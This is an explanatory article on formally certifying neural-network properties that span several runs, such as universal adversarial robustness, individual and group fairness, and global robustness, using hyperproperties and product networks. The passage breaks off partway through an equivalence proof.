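# Universal perturbations and fairness as properties of several runs of a classifier, and what it means to certify them

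## Classifiers, perturbations and formal proof

A neural classifier is a program that has learned from examples to assign each input to one of a fixed number of classes. For example, it may classify a photograph by the kind of object in it, or a loan application as "approve" or "refuse". A run is one evaluation of the classifier on one input. Some requirements concern a single run, such as labelling a particular photograph correctly, while others concern several runs together. A universal perturbation is one small change that, added to many different inputs, makes the classifier err on a large share of them, so testing it on one photograph cannot show that it is universal. Similarly, a lender's classifier discriminates by sex if it decides differently about two applicants who differ only in sex. Detecting this requires comparing the two decisions, since each may seem reasonable on its own.

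Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a required property. Its basic techniques for neural networks deal with a single run, and the techniques for several runs build on them.

### A small classifier and its margins

A feed-forward network computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and adds constants (the affine part), then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer gives one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

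Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, work through a network small enough to evaluate by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and two class scores, y₁ and y₂:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

On the input (1, 0), z₁ and z₂ are both 1, z₃ is 4 and z₄ is 1, so the scores are 4 and −9 and the answer is class 1. A margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, so if class 1 is correct, the margin here is 4 − (−9) = 13. A network with ten classes has nine margins for each input, and it classifies the input correctly when all nine are positive.

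A large margin at one input guarantees little about nearby inputs, because the scores may change steeply. The nearby inputs are usually taken to be those in a box of radius ε around the input x, which contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε. For an image, this means that every pixel may become slightly lighter or darker, independently of the others. The network is robust at x if it gives the correct class everywhere in the box, which means that all margins stay positive there. This is sample-wise robustness, since the worst perturbation may differ from sample to sample. An input in the box that gets the wrong class is an adversarial example. Testing can find adversarial examples but cannot prove that there are none, because the box contains infinitely many points.

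### What a verifier proves

A verifier takes a network, a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs, and tries to prove that every input meeting the precondition produces an output meeting the postcondition. For robustness, the precondition is that the input lies in the box, and the postcondition is that the margins are positive. In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's example, the network's two inputs each range over [−1, 1], which gives the box of radius 1 around the origin, and the postcondition is y₁ ≥ y₂.

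If the network were affine throughout, the proof would be easy, because an affine function over a box takes its extreme values at the corners. But the ReLUs make the network nonlinear. The input to unit z₁ is x₁ + x₂, which lies between −2 and 2, so the unit sometimes outputs zero and sometimes passes its input through. A linear relaxation replaces the unit with two straight lines that contain all its possible outputs. On the range [−2, 2], the upper line joins the points (−2, 0) and (2, 2), so its equation is 0.5z + 1, and the lower line can be 0. The relaxation also allows outputs that the unit cannot produce. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the lines allow anything from 0 to 1. For a general range from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. A unit whose input cannot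 change sign needs no relaxation.

Since the lines are affine, the verifier can substitute them into the next layer. The sum z₁ + 3z₂ is at most 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 3(0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1), which simplifies to 2x₁ − x₂ + 4 and never exceeds 7 on the square. The full calculation gives bounds of 0 and 7 for y₁, and −17.4 and 0 for y₂. The lower bound on y₁ equals the upper bound on y₂, so y₁ ≥ y₂ at every point of the square. The bounds are somewhat loose (the maximum of y₁ is actually 6, at the corner (1, −1)), but they are tight enough to prove the property. The postcondition would fail if it required y₁ > y₂, because both scores are exactly 0 at the input (−1, 0).

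A verifier is sound if it never certifies a property that fails. Verification by linear relaxation is sound, because the lines leave out no output that the network can produce. It is not complete: had the looseness pushed the upper bound on y₂ to 0.5, the verifier would have proved nothing, even though the property is true. A complete verifier settles every case, given enough time. One way to get completeness is to describe each ReLU exactly in a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a unit with input z between −2 and 2 and output a, the constraints are

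a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ 2b, a ≤ z + 2(1 − b), with b either 0 or 1.

The output must be 0 when b = 0 and z when b = 1. The verifier then uses a solver to search for an input in the square with y₁ < y₂. The solver either finds one, which is a counterexample, or shows that none exists, which is the proof.

Checking every case can take a long time, because each unit that can change sign doubles the number of cases. Verifying the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, so no known algorithm is fast on all of them. Branch and bound is the practical compromise. It relaxes the whole network first, and where the bounds are too loose it splits a unit into its two cases, bounds each case separately, and keeps splitting until every case has a proof or a counterexample appears. α,β-CROWN,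 which won the 2026 competition for such tools, combines branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and deducts 150 for a wrong answer, which suggests how much the field values soundness. However, many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network runs in finite-precision arithmetic, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that verdicts very close to a decision boundary can depend on how a particular machine rounds.

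### One perturbation for many inputs

Early work on adversarial examples computed a separate perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether one pattern could do for nearly all of them. They call a perturbation v universal if it meets two conditions:

1. ‖v‖ ≤ ξ. The norm ‖v‖ measures the size of the pattern, either by its largest single entry or by its Euclidean length, and ξ is the limit on that size.
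2. For an image x drawn at random from the population of natural images, the classifier gives x + v a different label from x with probability at least 1 − δ.

The probability in the second condition is the fooling rate. It measures how often the label changes, whether or not the original label was right, so it is not quite the same as lost accuracy. How high the rate must be for a perturbation to count as universal depends on context; Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, see no natural cutoff.

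A simple algorithm can search for such a pattern. It starts with a blank pattern and goes through a sample of images. Whenever the current pattern fails to fool an image, the algorithm estimates the smallest additional change that would move that image into another class, adds it to the pattern, and cuts the result back to the permitted size. It makes several passes and stops when the fooling rate on the sample is high enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran it on 10,000 training photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, against six leading image classifiers of the time. They let no entry of the pattern exceed 10, on a scale where the largest value in an average image is about 250. The patterns changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 photographs not used in the search, depending on the network. On one network, a universal perturbation of Euclidean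 length 2,000 fooled 85% of the photographs, while random noise of the same length fooled 10%.

A shared perturbation can beat noise by that much only if the boundaries between classes run in related directions around different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the direction of the shortest way out of the class for many images, and found that these directions are concentrated in a small part of the space of possible images. A random vector from that part fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of new images. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), a follow-up by most of the same researchers, traced the effect further, to the curvature of the boundary. Along certain directions shared by many images, the boundary curves around the image, so a short step is enough to cross it.

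Universal perturbations have practical advantages for an attacker. To tailor a perturbation, the attacker must have the exact input and solve an optimisation problem for it. A universal perturbation works without access to the input (*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, 2025), and the attacker can compute it in advance. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an attacker who fixes a patch to roadside infrastructure and may not know which model a passing vehicle uses. A pattern can still work on a model it was not computed for. The one that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for a network called VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on more than half of the photographs.

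Sample-wise robustness, by contrast, protects against an attacker who sees each input before choosing its perturbation. A network can lack this robustness on most inputs and still withstand every perturbation shared across inputs, so sample-wise robustness may be a stronger property than we need to prove against an attacker who must use the same perturbation on every input.

Newer networks still have this problem. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) generated universal perturbations with a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates candidate patterns and keeps the successful ones. After 64 generations, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, fell from 76.1% to 30.9% on ImageNet. The accuracy of ViT-B/16, which uses the more recent transformer design, fell less, from 81.1% to 58.2%. These figures are not directly comparable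 with the 2016 fooling rates, because they are accuracies and were measured under a softer limit on the size of the pattern.

### Similar applicants and equal rates

Fairness also depends on comparisons. Suppose a bank uses a classifier to decide on loans, and a woman and a man apply with the same income, debts and repayment history. If the bank lends to one and refuses the other, most people would call that unfair, even without knowing whether either loan was a good idea. Individual fairness requires that similar individuals get the same or similar outcomes. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects it with Aristotle's idea of "justice as consistency".

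The modern formulation comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). It assumes a task-specific measure of the distance d(x, y) between any two people, and a classifier that gives each person a probability for each outcome. The classifier is fair if the probabilities for x and y differ by no more than d(x, y). If two loan applicants are at distance 0.1 and the bank approves one with probability 0.7, it must approve the other with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. Choosing d means deciding which differences between applicants matter for a loan and by how much, and Dwork and colleagues count justifying such a measure among the most challenging parts of their proposal. They want the measure to be public, and they imagine a regulator or a civil rights organisation supplying it.

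Group fairness instead requires a rate to be nearly equal between groups. If the bank approves 40% of the men who apply, it should approve about 40% of the women. This requires no measure of similarity, which is part of its appeal, but it is easy to abuse. The bank could approve the most creditworthy men and the least creditworthy women at equal rates, then later cite the women's defaults as proof that it should never have lent to them. Dwork and colleagues list this among the practices that individual fairness rules out.

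Individual fairness does not guarantee equal rates either. Dwork and colleagues proved that it guarantees them between two groups only when the groups are close under d, which roughly means that members of one group can be matched with similar members of the other. If men and women who apply for loans have very different incomes, and d takes income into account, a bank can treat every similar pair alike and still approve the two groups at different rates.

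### Properties of one run and of several

Before anyone tried to verify a neural network, computer scientists had studied properties that compare several runs of a program, mostly in work on secrecy. A program that handles confidential data should satisfy noninterference, which *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004) describes as the requirement that secret inputs must not affect public outputs. Suppose a payroll program takes a public employee number and a secret salary, and prints the code 7. That run alone doesn't show whether the 7 depends on the salary. If a second run with the same employee number and a different salary prints 8, the two runs together show that the program leaks information about the salary. By contrast, a log of a single run can show that a program has broken a rule such as "never write to the network after reading a file".

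In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) turned this difference into a general theory. They call the record of a run a trace and treat a system as the set of all its traces. An ordinary property is a set of permitted traces, and a system has the property if all its traces are in that set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, and therefore a set of sets of traces, so whether a trace is allowed may depend on which other traces the system can produce. Examples include noninterference and the requirement that the mean response time over all runs stay below one second, which allows a slow run if enough other runs are fast.

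The number of runs needed to show a violation matters for proofs. A safety property forbids some bad thing that an observer can detect in finite time and that nothing afterwards can undo. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if the bad thing never involves more than k traces. Ordinary safety is the case k = 1, and noninterference for a deterministic program, like the payroll example, is the case k = 2. For larger k, suppose a system splits a secret into k shares and may output one share in each run. The requirement that it never reveal all k shares is k-safety. The bound on mean response time is not k-safety for any k, because however many slow runs an observer has collected, enough further quick runs would bring the mean back within the bound. A pair of inconsistent loan decisions resembles the leak in the payroll program, and a gap between approval rates is closer to the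 mean response time.

A verifier for ordinary safety properties can also check a k-safety property if it is given k copies of the system. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk showed this for secrecy with a construction they named self-composition, which copies a program P, renames every variable in the copy P′, and runs P′ after P. One run of the combined program contains two runs of P, so noninterference becomes an ordinary property of that one run. It holds if the public variables of P and P′ agree at the end whenever they agree at the start, whatever the secret ones were. Clarkson and Schneider proved the general version, that a system satisfies a k-safety hyperproperty exactly when k copies of the system, running in parallel, satisfy a corresponding ordinary safety property. The same construction works for classifiers, where the copies form a product network.

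Singh and colleagues make the corresponding distinction for neural networks, between specifications that each run must meet on its own and relational specifications, which tie several runs together. The field's shared tools have been slow to support relational specifications. According to Ladner and colleagues, VNN-LIB, the language used to write problems for the verification competition, could not express a property of several applications of the same network until version 2.0 came out in 2026.

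## How the properties are written as statements about several runs

A relational property has a precondition and a postcondition, like a property of one run, except that each concerns several runs together.

### The general form

Banerjee, Xu and Singh (2024), in *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, write a property of k runs of a network N as

for all x₁, …, xₖ: if Φ(x₁, …, xₖ), then Ψ(N(x₁), …, N(xₖ)).

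Each of x₁ to xₖ is now a whole input, such as a photograph, not one coordinate of an input. Φ is a precondition on the k inputs taken together, and Ψ is a postcondition on the k outputs. A counterexample is a list of k inputs that satisfy Φ but whose outputs violate Ψ. An ordinary verifier proves properties of this form with k = 1.

Φ usually combines conditions that restrict each input by itself, for example to a box around a particular photograph, with conditions that link the inputs, typically by limiting each coordinate of the difference xᵢ − xⱼ. If Φ has no linking conditions and Ψ sets a separate requirement for each output, the statement splits into k ordinary properties that a verifier can prove one at a time. Ψ consists of linear inequalities in the outputs, joined by "and" and "or". Requirements on margins take this form, so Ψ can include the requirement that the network classify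 x₁ correctly.

Properties other than robustness and fairness can be written in the same form. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, give the example of a bank. The rule that a person with no income should not get a loan concerns one run, while the rule that a person who is refused a loan should still be refused after a fall in income concerns two. For the second rule, Φ requires the two applications to be identical except for a lower income in the second, and Ψ rules out a refusal followed by an approval. Another of their examples, a program that lands a simulated spacecraft, uses 20 runs. Lowering the ground gives the craft more time, so the program should land successfully at least as often as before. Since chance affects each landing, Christakis and colleagues compare the number of successes in ten games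 with the lower ground and ten with the original.

Some requirements do not quite fit, because their postcondition must refer to the inputs as well as the outputs. Dwork and colleagues' definition of individual fairness lets the probabilities for two people differ by at most the distance between those people, so checking the two outputs requires knowing the two inputs. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) therefore lets Ψ depend on both. It also shows how to build Φ and Ψ into a larger network that an existing verifier can handle. This wider form covers Lipschitz continuity, which requires that, for some constant K, the outputs for any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs.

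### One perturbation shared by k inputs

Suppose that x₁\*, …, xₖ\* are k photographs whose correct classes are known. An attacker may choose one perturbation v, no larger than ε in any coordinate, and add it to all of them. In the precondition that Banerjee and colleagues use, each input lies in the box of radius ε around its own photograph, and for every pair

xᵢ − xⱼ = xᵢ\* − xⱼ\*.

The equation means the perturbed photographs differ from each other exactly as the originals do. Rearranging it gives xᵢ − xᵢ\* = xⱼ − xⱼ\*, so the attacker must have added the same v to both originals.

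The simplest postcondition Ψ is that the network classifies at least one of the k inputs correctly. A network that satisfies this statement is universally robust on the k photographs, because no allowed perturbation makes it misclassify all of them. If Ψ instead required the network to classify all k inputs correctly, it would make no difference that the inputs share a perturbation. The network would have to classify each photograph correctly under every allowed perturbation, which is sample-wise robustness.

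Universal robustness in this sense is a weak guarantee, since a perturbation that fools 99 photographs out of 100 does not violate it. A more useful postcondition counts the correct answers. Banerjee and colleagues define the worst-case universal accuracy as

a\* = (1/k) · min over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of the number of i for which N(xᵢ\* + v) is correct.

To guarantee an accuracy of 70% on ten photographs, Ψ must require at least seven correct answers. Equivalently, the network must classify at least one of any four photographs correctly. Four runs are therefore enough to show a violation if the same perturbation makes the network misclassify four of the photographs.

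Writing such a postcondition out in full can be impractical. The standard form joins a series of "or" clauses with "and". With ten classes, each input has nine margins, so putting "at least one of ten inputs is correct" into this form produces 9¹⁰ clauses, or about 3.5 billion. Banerjee and colleagues avoid this by giving each input a single variable for its smallest margin. If mᵢ(v) is the smallest margin of input i under the perturbation v, then the classifier gets all k inputs wrong exactly when every mᵢ(v) is negative. The verifier therefore only needs to prove that the largest of these k numbers is never negative.

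Sample-wise robustness on all k photographs implies universal robustness. If no perturbation of size ε makes the classifier misclassify a photograph, then no shared perturbation of that size does either, because the shared perturbation is one of them. By the same reasoning, if six of ten photographs are individually robust, the worst-case universal accuracy on the ten is at least 60%.

The converse fails. Banerjee and colleagues work with a network that takes two numbers, p and q, and computes

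u = ReLU(p − q), w = ReLU(q − 2p).

The score of class 1 is u − w, and the score of class 2 is w − u. The input (14, 11) belongs to class 1 and the input (11, 14) to class 2. A tie counts as correct, and a perturbation may change each coordinate by up to 6. Neither input is robust:

- Adding (−6, 6) to (14, 11) gives (8, 17). There u = 0 and w = 1, so the network wrongly answers class 2.
- Adding (6, −6) to (11, 14) gives (17, 8). There u = 9 and w = 0, so the network wrongly answers class 1.

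Yet no single perturbation fools both inputs. To fool (14, 11), a perturbation (a, b) must make w positive, which requires b − 2a > 17. Since a and b lie between −6 and 6, a must be below −5.5 and b above 5. The same perturbation moves (11, 14) so that p is below 5.5 and q is above 19. Then u is 0 and w is positive, so the network correctly outputs class 2. The worst-case universal accuracy is therefore 50%, although neither input is robust by itself.

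Banerjee and Singh (2024) conclude in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* that when each input has an adversarial example, a verifier that examines the inputs separately cannot prove that no common adversarial perturbation exists, however precise the verifier is.

The postcondition Ψ depends on the threat. If an attacker wants the network to put all k inputs into one class, such as "speed limit 80", Ψ requires at least one input to stay out of that class. Banerjee and Singh also consider a classifier that reads a string of binary digits, one image at a time, through a faulty device that distorts every image in the same way. Here Ψ limits the number of digits the classifier misreads.

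### Similar applicants

For individual fairness, Φ describes when two applicants count as similar. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, give each feature its own tolerance. If x[i] is the value of feature i for applicant x, two applicants x and x′ are similar when

|x[i] − x′[i]| ≤ δ[i] for every feature i.

Ψ requires the network to put x and x′ in the same class. A bank might set a tolerance of $500 for income, zero for missed payments, and a tolerance for sex wide enough to include every value. This definition is cruder than the one Dwork and colleagues proposed, because two people are either similar or not, and the outcome is a decision rather than a probability. The advantage for a verifier is that the condition consists of simple linear inequalities.

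The strictest notion of similarity sets every tolerance to zero except that of the protected attribute, so two applicants count as similar only if they agree in everything else. Boetius and Leue call this case dependency fairness and write it with one run for each value of the attribute. If the attribute has A values, Φ requires x₁ to have the first value, x₂ the second, and so on, while all other features are the same. Ψ requires all A inputs to get the same class. For an attribute with five values, the statement compares five copies of one application, whereas the pair version would compare ten pairs.

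The two ways of writing dependency fairness are equivalent when each run produces exactly one class. If five decisions are not all the same, two of them differ, and those two runs are a counterexample. Dependency fairness is therefore a 2-safety property even when the attribute has many values. The version with A runs is still convenient because one choice of the other features determines all the inputs.

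A single run cannot show that a classifier violates either kind of fairness. Suppose an auditor sees the bank's classifier refuse one applicant. A classifier that refuses everybody would have produced the same run, and it treats all similar applicants alike, so the auditor cannot rule out that the bank's classifier is fair. The same holds if the decision is an approval. Sample-wise robustness is different because, as Boetius and Leue explain, it starts from a known input with a known class. The auditor already knows the right answer, so one run on a nearby input is enough to show a violation. The fairness statement doesn't specify the right answer, so the auditor needs a second run to find an inconsistency.

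Fairness in this sense therefore does not measure whether the decisions are good, and a bank that refuses every applicant satisfies it. Boetius and Leue acknowledge that a developer can also satisfy dependency fairness trivially by withholding the attribute from the network. A network that never receives the applicant's sex cannot respond to a change in it, but it may still rely on a feature correlated with sex, such as occupation. No counterexample will show this, because Φ holds the occupation fixed while the sex changes.

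### Why nearby inputs cannot always share a class

Sample-wise robustness concerns boxes around chosen inputs and leaves the rest of the domain alone. Global robustness is meant to cover every possible input. The obvious way to write it uses two runs:

for all x, x′ in the domain: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then N gives x and x′ the same class.

Only a useless classifier, one that gives every image the same class, satisfies this. Suppose that every pixel has a value between 0 and 1 and that ε is 0.01. We can blend a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a lorry in 100 equal steps. No pixel changes by more than 0.01 in any step, so each image must have the same class as the one before it, and the lorry must have the same class as the cat. The same argument applies to any two images.

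The argument works in any connected domain, that is, one that does not fall into separate pieces. Any two inputs in such a domain can be joined by a chain of points, each at most ε from the next, however small ε is. Digital images have separate pixel values, usually 256 levels of brightness, but the argument still applies unless ε is smaller than one level, because a chain can change the pixels one level at a time. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, describe the same difficulty in terms of the decision boundary. Unless a model is degenerate, some points lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, and a small step across it changes the class.

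A workable definition must therefore treat the neighbourhood of the boundary differently. One repair allows the scores to change a little. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, call a network (ε, δ)-globally robust with respect to one of its outputs if

for all x, x′ in the domain: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then that output differs by at most δ between x and x′.

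The domain is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input coordinate. This definition suits networks whose output is a quantity. Fukuda and colleagues mention adaptive cruise control, where a small difference in the sensor readings should not lead to a drastically different action. The chain no longer rules out a useful network, because small changes in a score can add up to as much as 100δ over 100 steps. The chain does set a lower limit on δ. If a score differs by 5 between the cat and the lorry, δ must be at least 0.05.

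A tolerance on a classifier's scores is only an indirect guarantee about the class. If every score changes by at most δ, a margin changes by at most 2δ. An input whose margins all exceed 2δ therefore keeps its class throughout the box of radius ε around it, but an input with a smaller margin may not. The value of δ is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores. Dividing all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers but makes any given tolerance 1,000 times easier to meet. A certificate with δ = 0.1 is informative if the network's margins are typically around 10, but nearly uninformative if they are around 0.05.

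The other repair, from Leino and colleagues, adds an extra class, ⊥, which signals that the network is not robust at that input. The definition becomes

for all x, x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then N gives x and x′ the same class, or it gives at least one of them ⊥.

The chain from the cat to the lorry must now pass through images that the network labels ⊥. These images form a strip at least ε wide between the classes, so no single permitted step can cross it.

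A network can satisfy this definition and still give useful answers for many inputs. One way to build such a network is to take an ordinary classifier and replace its answer with ⊥ wherever a verifier cannot prove robustness within ε/2. If two inputs at most ε apart both keep their classes, their midpoint is within ε/2 of each. Since the classifier is robust at both inputs, it gives the midpoint the same class as each of them, so the two inputs have the same class.

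Unlike a tolerance on scores, the extra class gives a guarantee about the decision itself, but it leaves some inputs without a decision. Leino and colleagues point out that a network can satisfy the definition trivially by labelling everything ⊥. A proof of global robustness is therefore of little interest without the share of real inputs that the network classifies both correctly and with a class other than ⊥. Ideally, the network assigns ⊥ only to inputs unlike any real data. Boetius and Leue see this as an advantage in some applications, since an image that contains only noise need not be classified robustly.

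*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) presents a third repair, which requires the network to give two inputs the same class only when its confidence for one of them exceeds a threshold.

### Chains of similar applicants

Dependency fairness also covers every possible input and requires pairs of inputs to share a class, but here the chain argument does not force all inputs into one class. Suppose that the protected attribute is sex and that similar applicants must agree in everything else. From a woman with an income of $20,000, the only permitted step is to a man with the same income and other features, and the only step from him is back to her. No chain reaches an applicant with a different income, so the classifier can still approve applicants at one income and refuse them at another. Any classifier that ignores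 sex satisfies the property, however it uses the other features.

This changes once the numeric features may vary as well. Athavale and colleagues state global fairness for two applicants whose protected attributes differ and whose other features are within ε of each other. If the permitted difference in income is $100, a woman with an income of $20,000 must get the same decision as a man with $20,100, who must get the same decision as a woman with $20,200. After 800 such steps, a woman with an income of $100,000 must also get that decision. If the numeric features can take every value in their ranges, the same reasoning applies to all of them, and the decision cannot depend on income, debt or age. It can still depend on categorical features, such as the type of employment, because a small tolerance does not permit a step from one category to another.

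Some verification methods divide the applicants by category and require everyone within a division to receive the same class. Differences in numeric features alone can then never lead to different classes, which Athavale and colleagues regard as a strong limitation. A bank that wants to tolerate small differences in income but still use income as a criterion needs one of the repairs for global robustness.

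The original proposal of Dwork and colleagues already contains such a repair, because it gives each applicant a probability of approval, which can rise gradually with income. If two applicants whose incomes differ by $100 are at distance 0.002, their probabilities may differ by 0.002, and over 800 such steps the probability can rise from 0 to 1. A yes-or-no decision corresponds to a probability of 0 or 1, so two different decisions are at distance 1, and any two applicants closer than that must get the same decision. Everyone along the chain must then get the same decision, so a deterministic version of the definition needs some other repair.

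### Rates over a population

For a population of applicants and a permitted gap τ, group fairness requires

|P(N approves x, given that x is a woman) − P(N approves x, given that x is a man)| ≤ τ.

The probabilities refer to an applicant drawn at random from the population. Any violation of individual fairness can be shown with a single pair of decisions, whereas a gap between rates depends on decisions across the population. The number of runs needed to prove a gap depends on whether the population is finite.

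Suppose first that the distribution of applicants is continuous, in the sense that any exact combination of features has probability zero. An auditor who can choose inputs and see the decisions observes the classifier approve 1,000 men and refuse 1,000 women. These observations don't logically rule out a fair classifier. A classifier that refuses only those 1,000 women's exact combinations of features, and approves everyone else, would produce the same decisions. Those combinations have a total probability of zero, so its approval rate is 100% in both groups. The same construction works for any finite number of runs.

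Group fairness over such a population is therefore a hyperproperty, but it is not k-safety for any k. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty hyperliveness if every finite set of observations is compatible with some system that satisfies it, and they give the bound on mean response time as an example. Group fairness is also hyperliveness, but it doesn't need further runs to outweigh the observed ones, because those have probability zero in a continuous population.

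A sufficiently large neural network can confine the refusals to arbitrarily small regions around the 1,000 women, with a total probability below τ. The argument therefore holds for every permitted gap above zero, even if the network cannot change its answer at isolated points because its scores vary continuously.

The result limits what an auditor can deduce from a finite list of decisions alone. If the auditor draws applicants at random from the population, the observed rates are evidence about the true ones, and statistical methods can bound the gap with a stated probability of error. A verifier that can read the network's weights also has more information, since the weights determine the decision on every input. Group fairness over a continuous population still cannot be expressed as an ordinary safety property of k copies of the network, for any fixed k.

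The same limit applies to worst-case universal accuracy over a population. If some classifier meets the requirement, changing its answers at finitely many points does not change its accuracy under any perturbation. So no finite set of runs can prove that a perturbation is universal for a continuous population, although k runs are enough to decide this for k given photographs.

On a finite dataset of n people, n runs suffice for group fairness too. Φ requires x₁ to xₙ to be the people in the dataset, and Ψ limits the gap between the two groups' shares of approvals. Fewer runs can be enough to prove a violation. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, and the permitted gap is 10 percentage points. If the classifier approves 60 men and refuses 51 women, at least 60% of the men and at most 49% of the women are approved. These 111 runs prove a gap of at least 11 points, whatever the other 89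 decisions are. Any violation of this limit can be shown with 111 well-chosen runs, but not with fewer. A proof for the dataset covers only the people in it, so it does not extend to next year's applicants.

The table lists the definitions side by side. A violation of a property defined over more than two runs may need fewer runs than the definition uses.

| Property | Number of runs | What links the inputs | What the outputs must satisfy | Counterexample |
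|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-wise robustness | 1 | Nothing; the input lies within ε of a known input | Correct class | One nearby input with the wrong class |
| Universal robustness on k inputs | k | The same perturbation, of size at most ε, applies to all | At least one correct class | One perturbation that fools all k inputs |
| Worst-case universal accuracy of at least m/k | k | The same perturbation, of size at most ε, applies to all | At least m correct classes | One perturbation that fools k − m + 1 inputs |
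| Dependency fairness | A, one for each value of the protected attribute | All other features are equal | One class for all A inputs | Two applicants who differ only in the attribute and get different decisions |
| Individual fairness (pair version) | 2 | Each feature differs by no more than its tolerance | Same class | Two similar applicants with different decisions |
| Global robustness with a tolerance on scores | 2 | The inputs are at most ε apart | Scores differ by at most δ | Two nearby inputs with a score difference above δ |
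| Global robustness with an extra class | 2 | The inputs are at most ε apart | Same class, or ⊥ for at least one input | Two nearby inputs with different classes, neither of them ⊥ |
| Group fairness on a dataset of n people | n | Together the inputs make up the dataset | Approval rates differ by at most τ | Enough decisions to prove a larger gap, at most n |
| Group fairness over a continuous population | No finite number | All inputs come from one distribution | Approval rates differ by at most τ | No finite set of runs |

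## Turning several runs into one run of a larger network

Most verifiers accept one network, one box of inputs and a condition on the outputs. They can still prove a property of k runs if someone first builds a larger network, called a product network, that performs all k runs at once. This is the self-composition of Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, applied to networks instead of programs. Khedr and Shoukry's CertiFair uses a product network to compare pairs of applicants. Boetius and Leue give a general method that covers many other properties.

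### Generator, copies and checker

Their larger network has three parts. A generator G takes a point w from a box W and turns it into k inputs x₁, …, xₖ that satisfy the precondition Φ. Then k copies of the classifier N, all with the same weights, process one input each. Finally, a checker S takes the k inputs and the k outputs and returns a single number, which is non-negative exactly when the postcondition Ψ holds. The whole network computes

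N′(w) = S(x₁, …, xₖ, N(x₁), …, N(xₖ)), where (x₁, …, xₖ) = G(w).

Boetius and Leue call a property that has such a G and S a neural-network-defined hyperproperty. G and S are neural networks only in the sense that they consist of affine steps and ReLUs. Their designer sets the weights by hand so that the networks express Φ and Ψ exactly, whereas a trained network would only approximate them.

The generator G is needed because Φ links the inputs, while the coordinates of a box vary independently. If an attacker adds one perturbation v to k photographs x₁\*, …, xₖ\*, then W is the box of allowed perturbations, with every coordinate between −ε and ε, and G(v) = (x₁\* + v, …, xₖ\* + v). This box has only as many dimensions as one photograph, however large k is. For two inputs at most ε apart, a point of W consists of an input x and a perturbation v, and G returns x and x + v, with any coordinate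 of x + v outside the domain moved to the nearest limit.

The checker needs the inputs for some postconditions. For Lipschitz continuity with constant K, for example, S is K times the distance between the two inputs, minus the distance between the two outputs.

### Minimum, maximum and absolute value from ReLUs

G and S often need functions that are not affine. Three of them are easy to build:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b

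min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b)

|a| = max(a, −a)

If a is 5 and b is 3, ReLU(a − b) is 2, and adding b gives 5. If a is 3 and b is 5, ReLU(a − b) is 0, and adding b gives 5 again. The network has to carry b past the ReLU unchanged, either through a connection that skips the layer or as ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), which equals b. To find the maximum of a longer list, the network compares two numbers at a time, so it needs one fewer ReLU than the list has entries.

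With these functions, G can keep a coordinate x between limits l and u by computing min(max(x, l), u), and S can evaluate logical conditions. The inequality p ≥ q holds exactly when p − q is non-negative, so two inequalities both hold when the minimum of their differences is non-negative, and at least one holds when the maximum is non-negative.

For universal robustness, S is the largest of the photographs' smallest margins. For a worst-case universal accuracy of m/k, S is the m-th largest of these smallest margins, which a network can compute by sorting them with pairs of minima and maxima.

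### Why the two problems are equivalent

Boetius and Leue's theorem states that N satisfies the property of k runs if and only if N′(w) ≥ 0 for every w in W. They derive it in one line from their definitions.

Suppose N′(w) ≥ 0 for every w in W, and take any k inputs that satisfy Φ. G can produce every such list of inputs, so it produces this one from some w in W. Since N′(w) ≥ 0, the checker returns a non-negative number for these inputs and their outputs, so Ψ holds.

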